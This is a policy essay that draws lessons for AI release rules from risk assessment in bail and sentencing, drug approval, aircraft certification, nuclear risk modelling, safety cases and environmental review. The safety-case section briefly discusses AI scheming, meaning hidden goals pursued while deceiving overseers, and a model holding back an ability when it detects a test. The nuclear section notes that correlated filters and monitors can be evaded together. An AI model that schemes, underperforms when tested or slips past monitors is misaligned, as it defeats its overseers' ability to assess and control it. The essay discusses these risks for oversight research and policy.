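Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state received a score predicting whether eligible people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences would be convicted of another felony within three years. Anyone who scored below a cut-off was recommended for diversion, which meant probation or a shorter stay in jail, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

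*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) first compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion were diverted.

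The researchers then compared how sentences changed for eligible and ineligible defendants once judges began receiving the score. They found no net effect on how many eligible people went to jail or for how long, because shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer ones for people with high scores cancelled out. Reoffending should have fallen if the score had helped judges jail the people most likely to reoffend, but the researchers found no robust evidence of a fall. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

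Judges' leniency toward young defendants is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who overrode the score for a 20-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and still thought prison unjust. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

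Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. This disparity and Black defendants' higher average scores widened racial gaps in sentencing in the courts that responded most to the score. Across the state, racial gaps did not measurably change, though the data could not exclude a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. A legislature that checked only the formula would have missed the difference in how judges applied leniency.

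Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50% to 300%. People just above a cut-off did receive longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell overall after Virginia introduced the score, which its designers probably did not expect. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency, since they could point to it if the person offended again.

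### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, researchers could directly observe what judges did without a score, which the Kentucky and Virginia studies had to estimate. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for arrested people but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, so the cases that came with a score were selected at random.

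The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and of committing a new crime from one to six, and flags a risk of violence. A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines these ratings with local policy to produce a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a promise to return that requires no deposit.

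*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, each with a year of follow-up. The percentages below come from the paper's published counts.

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
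| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are almost the same. With this many cases, the trial can rule out a change of more than about four percentage points in the use of signature bonds, but not a smaller one. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The score had no substantial effect on racial differences.

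Similar totals could still hide better decisions, if judges had released safer people and required bail from riskier ones. Checking this is difficult because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around the problem. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can observe the first kind but not the second. However, random assignment means that both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well. If judges with the score give signature bonds to more of those people, they must be giving cash bail to fewer. Therefore:

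change in error rate = change in share with a signature bond and a new crime − change in share with a signature bond and no new crime.

In the published counts, the first share fell from 22.4% to 21.3% and the second rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. The error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 percentage points, give or take about seven points, so a modest gain remains possible. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

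The study also estimated that, if the recommendation had replaced the judge, it would have made more mistakes than the judges did about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. This result is stronger evidence against the recommendation than against the underlying score, because a more lenient cut-off on the same score would have produced fewer such errors.

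Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it, and still differed in 24% when they did. The trial may understate the effect of the scores, because the same judges handled cases with and without them and may have applied what they learned from the scores to the cases without them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can shift such estimates. Researchers have since run a similar trial in Utah, where judges decide from paper files without a live hearing, according to *Triage Score* (2026).

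Dane County ended randomisation before the trial's results were published. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that judges would receive the score for eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), appeared that August. The final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise, followed four years after the county's decision.

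### Good predictions and good decisions

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, separates three questions: how well a risk score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A score can predict well without predicting better than a judge, and even one that predicts better may not improve judges' decisions.

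Reported AUCs for six pretrial instruments range from 0.64 to 0.73, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but far from a perfect 1. The best-known evidence on whether predictions could improve bail decisions is a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on past bail cases. They estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges they studied had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% predicted risk.

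Such gains depend on judges following the algorithm. Suppose a court has 200 defendants and room in jail for 100. A score labels half of them low risk, with a 10% chance of a new offence, and half high risk, with a 40% chance. If the judge's choices are unrelated to risk, about 25 of the 100 people released will offend. If the judge releases everyone labelled low risk, the number falls to about ten. If the judge follows the score in only a fifth of cases and otherwise decides as before, the number is about 22. The score's AUC is 0.70 in all three cases, so a validation study would not show whether using it prevented 15 offences, three or none.

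Requiring judges to follow the score would not necessarily be better, because it would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Victoria Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm by overriding it. These judges seemed to use facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, well. The judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor guide to misconduct.

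Overall, the review found that scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It found no sign that judges rely on them too heavily, a common fear among lawyers. The literature search was not exhaustive, and most of the studies covered are American, but the review's overall finding agrees with the results from Dane County and Virginia.

### New Jersey and the case for reform

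Supporters of risk assessment can point to places, most notably New Jersey, that released many more people without a clear rise in crime. New Jersey's reform took effect on 1 January 2017, and judges there almost stopped using cash bail. According to the state judiciary, the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell 44%, from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018.

The judiciary also compared defendants from 2014 and 2017. The share charged with a new serious offence while awaiting trial rose from 12.7% to 13.7%, and the rate of appearance in court fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. These changes were small compared with the large fall in detention. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Jaclyn Jahn and colleagues compared New Jersey with a weighted combination of other states and found no increase in gun violence associated with the reform.

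The PSA was only one part of that reform. The state also let judges detain dangerous defendants without bail, set deadlines for bringing cases to trial, and created a service to supervise people after release. A 2019 evaluation by the research organisation MDRC found that police made fewer arrests for minor offences and issued summonses more often, which kept people out of jail before a judge could see a score. The jail population had already fallen to 7,173 by the end of 2016, so more than two-fifths of the three-year drop came before the law took effect.

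MDRC also studied Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014 along with new bail policies. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the county then used money bail less and detained fewer people, with no evidence of more missed court dates or new charges. But the county had already been using an older risk instrument, so having a score cannot by itself explain the improvement.

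The broadest evidence in favour is a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues. Across 22 studies, places that adopted risk assessment had lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly lower odds of reoffending (0.85). If half of all defendants would otherwise go to jail, the first ratio implies that about 39% would with risk assessment. However, Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. Places that adopt risk assessment have often already decided to jail fewer people, so the assessments may not have caused the drop in incarceration.

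These results are stronger evidence for bail reform than for the score. In Dane County, where random assignment isolated the score's effect, the score made little difference. A score may still help make reform politically possible by reassuring legislators that dangerous people will stay in jail, but none of these studies measured that effect.

### How a model release differs from a bail hearing

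All this research concerns courts, and none of the researchers applied it to the release of AI models. Any lesson for AI is therefore an inference, limited by the differences between the two settings.

| | Bail or sentencing | Release of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable decisions | Thousands a year | A few a year per developer, each about a different model |
| Outcomes | Mostly known within a few years | For catastrophic harm, usually no past cases at all |
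| Who bears the cost of a wrong release | Usually one victim or a few | Possibly a large part of the public |
| Who decides | A judge with no financial stake | In most cases the developer, which profits from release |
| What the decision-maker can change | Conditions such as bail or supervision | The model, its safeguards and who may use it |

Most of these differences make the AI decision harder, but the last one makes it easier. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can retrain the model, add protections and test it again, while a judge has to decide about the person in the courtroom.

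Judges and developers have different incentives to override a risk assessment. A judge may depart from a score out of mercy, habit or prejudice, but earns nothing by doing so. A developer that releases a model despite a worrying result gains revenue at once. The court studies may therefore understate how often developers would set aside an inconvenient assessment. They may also overstate it, because a company that causes a disaster could lose its business, while a judge rarely loses a post over one bad decision to release a defendant.

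### Rules for acting on an assessment

Virginia's experience suggests that a law should state what an assessment is for. The legislature wanted to divert people unlikely to reoffend, but judges also cared about blame, and the score could not settle that conflict. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) argues that instruments used in courts should report "how much risk, and risk of what", with lower confidence when a case is unlike those in their data. It argues against labels such as "high risk" because mock jurors who see them greatly overestimate the probability.

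Applied to AI, this would require a developer to state which attacks the model can help with, for which users, and how sure the testers are, rather than just report a "high" cyber capability. An exact probability of catastrophe, though, would usually be false precision. The law would also have to specify what follows from the finding and whether the developer may weigh commercial benefits against it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose partly because OpenAI's framework left the consequence of a "high" rating open to argument.

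A law should also specify who may override an assessment, and requiring them to give reasons is probably too weak on its own. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommended release, and they still returned to their old habits. In Virginia, judges who ignored a recommendation for diversion and imposed the ordinary jail sentence didn't have to justify it in writing, because that sentence still followed the sentencing guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac argue that without a meaningful penalty for departing from recommendations, scores are unlikely to be an effective way to carry out reform.

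For model releases, it would make sense to treat the two directions of override differently. A developer should be free to delay a release that its tests support, because extra caution seldom endangers the public. Releasing a model that has crossed a danger threshold should require written reasons before the launch and the agreement of someone who does not profit from the release. The evidence that some judges override well is a reason to allow exceptions. But those judges' skill could be seen only across many cases with known outcomes, and a developer has no such record to justify similar trust.

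The clearest lesson from sources on courts is that risk assessment tools need local revalidation. Moore and colleagues want periodic audits in each jurisdiction, because policing, populations and support programmes differ from place to place and change over time. Carlo Esqueda, Dane County's clerk of courts, said in a release from Dane County CJC (2024) that without local testing "the results may be unforeseen and unexpected". Such checks are affordable. In Pennington County, South Dakota, PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) describes a validation that used 4,570 cases.

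In AI, the nearest equivalent to using a risk assessment in a new county is using a test on a stronger model, on a model with new tools, or for customers in a different line of work. Developers can revalidate their tests for common faults, as OpenAI did by comparing its forecasts with real conversations. For tests of pandemic or mass cyberattack risk, they can check only the earlier steps, such as whether a written biology exam predicts how well novices perform harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help.

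Finally, governments should measure both how well an assessment predicts and how it affects decisions. Nobody can randomly assign dangerous models to release, but a regulator could copy part of the Dane County design. Each developer would record its planned release date, safeguards and access rules before seeing the final test results, then record what it did afterward. If results never changed a plan, even when they were bad, the assessment would be a formality. A developer might write an artificially cautious first plan or change its model during testing, so an outside evaluator would also need to see the earlier records.

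If all developers together made 100 covered releases a year, it would take about 19 years to match the number of cases in the first Dane County analysis, and even that analysis could not rule out a modest effect. Regulators would therefore have to study individual decisions closely rather than rely on statistics. They should also be wary of early reports of success from whoever designed or paid for an instrument, such as Kentucky's 15%. Funding does not decide every result, though, since the foundation behind the PSA helped to pay for the Dane County trial that found little effect. A legislature could set a date in the law for evaluating the assessment and require a new vote to keep it after that, so that it does not become permanent before anyone knows whether it works.

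## What do the laws on medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants and the environment teach?

Medicines law comes closest to letting an assessment decide the outcome, because a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator accepts its evidence. This works partly because doctors largely agree on how to test a drug, while researchers do not agree on how to test frontier models. The laws on aircraft, nuclear plants, oil platforms and environmental damage are more useful as warnings of how an assessment can fail when the company's own staff do the checking, when a precise estimate hides large uncertainty, or when people care more about finishing the document than about the danger.

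### Medicines: no sale without proof

American law puts the burden of proof on the drug maker. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from selling a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the studies on the drug. If the evidence is weak, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse approval without proving the drug is dangerous.

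Before 1962, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for more evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, which kept it off the American market. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress then passed a 1962 law that ended automatic approval. According to the opinion in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, the law also let the government refuse a drug for lack of "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning well-controlled studies by qualified experts.

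A company usually tests a drug on animals, then on a few healthy people for basic toxicity (phase 1), and then on patients for safety and effectiveness (phases 2 and 3). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* explains that studies must separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the natural course of the disease or the placebo effect. Researchers often do this by giving the drug to randomly chosen patients and comparing them with the rest.

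The later trials catch serious mistakes. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* describes products that looked promising in phase 2 and then failed. Fourteen were ineffective, one was unsafe, and seven were both. Pfizer's torcetrapib, for example, raised "good" cholesterol as intended, but in a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. The FDA chose these cases to illustrate the value of later trials, and companies might have run some of the trials anyway to persuade doctors. Still, without a duty to prove effectiveness, a company could have started selling after phase 2.

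Such evidence is expensive. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of developing a drug at $172.7 million, or $879.3 million after including failed drugs and the cost of capital. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a mean of $1.31 billion but a median of $708 million, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Regulation causes only part of these costs. Clinical development accounts for 50% to 58% of research costs, according to *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), and a careful company would do some of that work even if no law required it.

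Delaying a drug's approval can also kill people. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that reached American patients three years after Europeans, and cites estimates that delays to such drugs cause thousands of deaths a year. The essay argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. Officials do have this incentive, but the number of deaths is hard to establish because nobody recorded who would have taken the drug. The essay also says that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, but most of that time is spent on discovery and trials, and the FDA's own review normally takes about eight to twelve months.

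The FDA can require less evidence without a new law. In February 2026, two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally accept one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two. Confirmatory evidence should offset some of that added risk. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the statute has allowed single-trial approvals since 1997, so the agency only had to change its policy. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the change.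 A licensing law for AI would leave its regulator similar discretion unless Congress wrote the standard of evidence into it.

### An FDA for AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said future AI models should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The June executive order did not go nearly that far, but the comparison has remained central to the American debate.

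Supporters value the FDA as much for the evidence it leads companies to produce as for the drugs it blocks. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The report adds that a company that needs approval has a strong motive to comply, while large technology firms can treat fines as an ordinary expense.

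Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identify another incentive in *An FDA for AI*. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so even a profitable company wants the regulator's goodwill for its next application. The same is probably true of AI developers, because they replace their models even faster.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about the rest of the comparison. A drug is a fixed molecule, so the experience of a thousand patients helps predict how the next one will respond, whereas a customer can change a model's risks by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools. Drug regulators also know where to look for most harms, such as in the liver, and these harms are usually common enough to measure in a trial, unlike AI catastrophes. Finally, a failed drug does little damage if it stays in the laboratory, while the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can cause harm before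 it is released.

Opponents make similar points. The think tank AEI rejects the FDA approach because "AI models are not drugs". *Out of Control* adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, and that delaying a general-purpose model could slow progress across the economy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes approval before release. But it considers the White House's informal vetting in 2026 worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

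A legislature could immediately put the burden of proof on AI companies, as medicines law does on drug makers, but AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial. Without agreed tests, companies would not know what to prove, and officials could refuse a model for almost any reason. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours considering approval for frontier AI, therefore recommends several preparatory steps before an approval regime begins.

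Uncertainty also remains after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26. A regulator that approved an AI model on condition of later tests would need the power to withdraw approval if the tests were never done.

### Aircraft: the regulator's work on the company's payroll

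The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. These "authorized representatives" act for the FAA but are paid by the manufacturer. The arrangement gives the FAA expertise that it could not easily hire. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

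In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Both had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had let MCAS act on a reading from a single sensor. In each crash, that sensor failed and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how the MCAS software got through certification. Classifying MCAS as safety-critical would have drawn more attention from the FAA, but Boeing did not do so. Boeing also feared that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to extra costs, closer certification and more pilot training, so it planned to play down that it was new. An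 authorized representative agreed to the plan in 2013. In a simulator test, Boeing's own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Government employees were not a complete safeguard either, since the committee documents cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules, so a compliance audit like the one in Illinois's AI law might have found little wrong.

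There is a reasonable case for delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound overall, though it recommended improvements. The FAA also relied on manufacturers' staff throughout the nine years from 2009 to 2018 when no passenger died in an accident on an American passenger airline.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve each new company representative individually, and the company may not interfere with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how a system behaves and their assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must check those assumptions before it delegates decisions about critical design features.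 In 2024, an expert panel created under the act reported that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives.

The American state laws on frontier AI rely on companies even more than aviation law does. The employees who assess a model have no duty to represent the state, and no official approves their appointment. Legislators could borrow the ban on interference and the duty to disclose worrying test results without creating a licensing system. California's proposed embedded evaluators would go further, since they would not be company employees. The independent investigations of AI incidents that METR calls for resemble those that specialist agencies conduct after air crashes.

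The 737 MAX also shows the danger of shortcuts for updated products. Boeing had it certified as an amendment to a 1967 design, the twelfth such derivative. The EU Code's lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models carry the same danger. If a developer gave a familiar model the ability to control other computers and treated this as a small update, the assessment could miss the risks of that change. The lighter rules don't apply to models that raise new scenarios of harm, but the developer is the first to judge whether a scenario is new.

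Risk assessment in aviation relies on standards and data that AI lacks. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such a figure with tests of each part and records from millions of flights. AI developers have no agreed figure to meet and no comparable records. Authorities also grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but nobody can withdraw the copies of a model that people have downloaded.

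### Nuclear plants: a number for a disaster that has not happened

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster before one had occurred. They developed probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks the disaster into smaller failures whose chances they can estimate from tests and operating records.

An event tree shows how failures combine. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency cooling fails in 1 of 100 such breaks, and the core then melts. The containment building, which is meant to hold in the radioactive material, fails in 1 of 10 meltdowns.

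| Does the emergency cooling work? | Does the containment hold? | Result | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | No meltdown | 990 in 1 million reactor-years |
| No | Yes | Meltdown, little release | 9 in 1 million reactor-years |
| No | No | Meltdown and large release | 1 in 1 million reactor-years |

The last figure is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10. A full assessment has thousands of branches. It also has three levels, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. The first estimates how often the core is damaged, the second how often radioactive material escapes, and the third how the release affects people and the environment.

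The multiplication is easy to get wrong because one cause may disable several protections at once. Suppose that in 1 in 1,000 pipe breaks, the earthquake that broke the pipe also disables the cooling and cracks the containment. This adds another large release per million reactor-years, which doubles the risk even though every number in the table is correct.

The *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large assessment of this kind. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary also estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, roughly once in a million years.

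Critics objected that nobody could know such a figure so precisely. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve and operator mistakes.

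The accident strengthened the case for the study's method but further weakened confidence in its overall risk estimate. The study had already identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and regulators used such analyses more after the accident. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage. That rate, one per 2,900 reactor-years, is about seven times the 1975 estimate, though the study covered only two American designs. Three of the five were at Fukushima in Japan, where a single tsunami disabled the power supplies of several reactors at once.

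Regulators now combine these estimates with fixed requirements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes how the nuclear industry also uses deterministic analysis to check whether a plant would withstand a limited set of specified accidents, however unlikely. The basic protections therefore stay in place even if a probability estimate is wrong.

Some AI researchers want to adapt the method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the areas of life it could affect. They would trace how each could lead to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity, and combine the results in a report card. Dangers would be harder to overlook, and critics could see which assumptions to challenge.

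Risk estimates for AI models have much weaker support than those for a reactor. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, but the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from an AI model came from an event tree made entirely of guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that the classical method assumes engineers can list most ways of failing in advance, whereas language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

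Common causes of failure may also matter more in AI. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail in 1 of 10,000 cases. But if they rely on similar models, a disguise that gets past the filter might also get past the monitor half the time, so both would fail in 1 of 200 cases. An AI law could require developers to test their protections together and to state the uncertainty in every estimate. Letting a low overall probability excuse a developer from basic protections would be unwise.

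### Oil platforms and the safety case

A regulator can also ask the operator to argue that its installation is safe. Britain adopted this approach offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988. Workers on the North Sea platform had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

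Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator make this argument, with evidence, in a safety case. Regulations made in 1992 required this and barred operators from running a platform until the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, had accepted their case.

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. An operator might claim that everyone on an offshore platform could survive a gas fire. It would then have to show that the alarms detect a leak, that the walls around the living quarters resist fire for 60 minutes, and that the crew can reach the lifeboats within 40 minutes. Tests and drills provide the evidence. An inspector who learns that night-time drills take 70 minutes can see at once which part of the argument fails.

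This approach suits complicated installations because the operator knows its own equipment best and the government does not have to foresee every design. But people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 critique of safety cases.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared with the Ministry of Defence, had rated such a fire as improbable. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was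 safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger instead of reassurance.

AI developers have also begun to write safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes for both company policy and regulation. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers judged it by the standards for deploying a model, which are stricter than those for research. They found that it did not make clear which decisions it was meant to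 support, that its hazard analysis was limited, and that it did not adequately describe the model together with the people and software that would oversee it.

The reviewers' most important objection was that DeepMind's tests showed only what the model did in particular tasks, which did not establish the claim that it lacked a dangerous ability altogether. An oil company can burn a sample wall for an hour and measure the result, but an AI developer cannot yet look inside a model and confirm that an ability is absent. A model that detects a test may also not show an ability it has.

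The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, arguments for why the safety claim might be false, to offset the authors' confirmation bias. This is the best available answer to the Nimrod problem, and a law could easily require developers to publish or file the strongest argument against release, written by someone outside the team that built the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which reconsiders the foundations of AI safety cases, cites the Nimrod Review, so some AI researchers already know the precedent. Requiring a regulator's acceptance would be harder to transfer to AI, but without it a safety case is only a better-organised version of the reports that developers publish now.

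### The environment: study first, then decide as you like

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions to approve private projects. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains that the statement must cover reasonably foreseeable effects and a reasonable range of alternatives. The agency can then approve the most damaging alternative, as long as it has studied the effects properly and no other law forbids it.

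Environmental impact statements take a long time. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements, 15 of which took between 13 and 14 years. The median time was 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. The Council (2019) had earlier found that draft statements averaged 586 pages without appendices. Congress has since set general limits of two years and 150 to 300 pages. However, only about 1% of reviews require a full statement, and the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

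Lawsuits help explain the length of the reviews. A court could block a project if the agency had overlooked an effect, so agencies had a reason to cover every effect they could. The R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with quick reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. The Forest Service also makes many disputed decisions about logging, so its speed may not be the cause of the lawsuits.

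In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with agencies' environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval, partly because the agency had not fully studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining it might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025).

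Justice Kavanaugh's opinion had the support of five justices, according to Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins In NEPA* (2025). It called for a "course correction" and, in a passage that the law firm Greenberg Traurig quotes, described NEPA as a "purely procedural statute". According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, courts must defer to agencies on what to study, and even a faulty study does not always require a judge to cancel the approval. The act remains in force, but the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the repeal of the common regulations on how agencies carry it out.

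It is hard to tell whether the studies improve decisions, since nobody can observe what an agency would have done without one. In one clear success, comments in the late 1990s on a draft statement for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory led officials to examine the wildfire danger and clear vegetation near stored waste before a large fire reached the site in 2000. But supporters select such cases because they went well. A 2007 review of research on environmental impact assessment by Stephen Jay and colleagues concluded that its influence on decisions was relatively limited. Developers may also drop bad plans because they expect a public study, and a count of finished statements would not include those plans.

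In the AI debate, companies have cited environmental review mainly to warn about delay, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its comparison to California's environmental review law. The concern would be justified if a law required studies on this scale, because at the 2024 median of 2.2 years, most models would be replaced before their studies were finished.

SB 53, the law California passed, has the opposite weakness. Like NEPA, it requires no particular decision, but it doesn't give outsiders the two opportunities that make NEPA influential. Under NEPA, a public agency must normally publish a draft statement and answer comments before it decides, and people whom the project would harm can ask a court to enforce the procedure.

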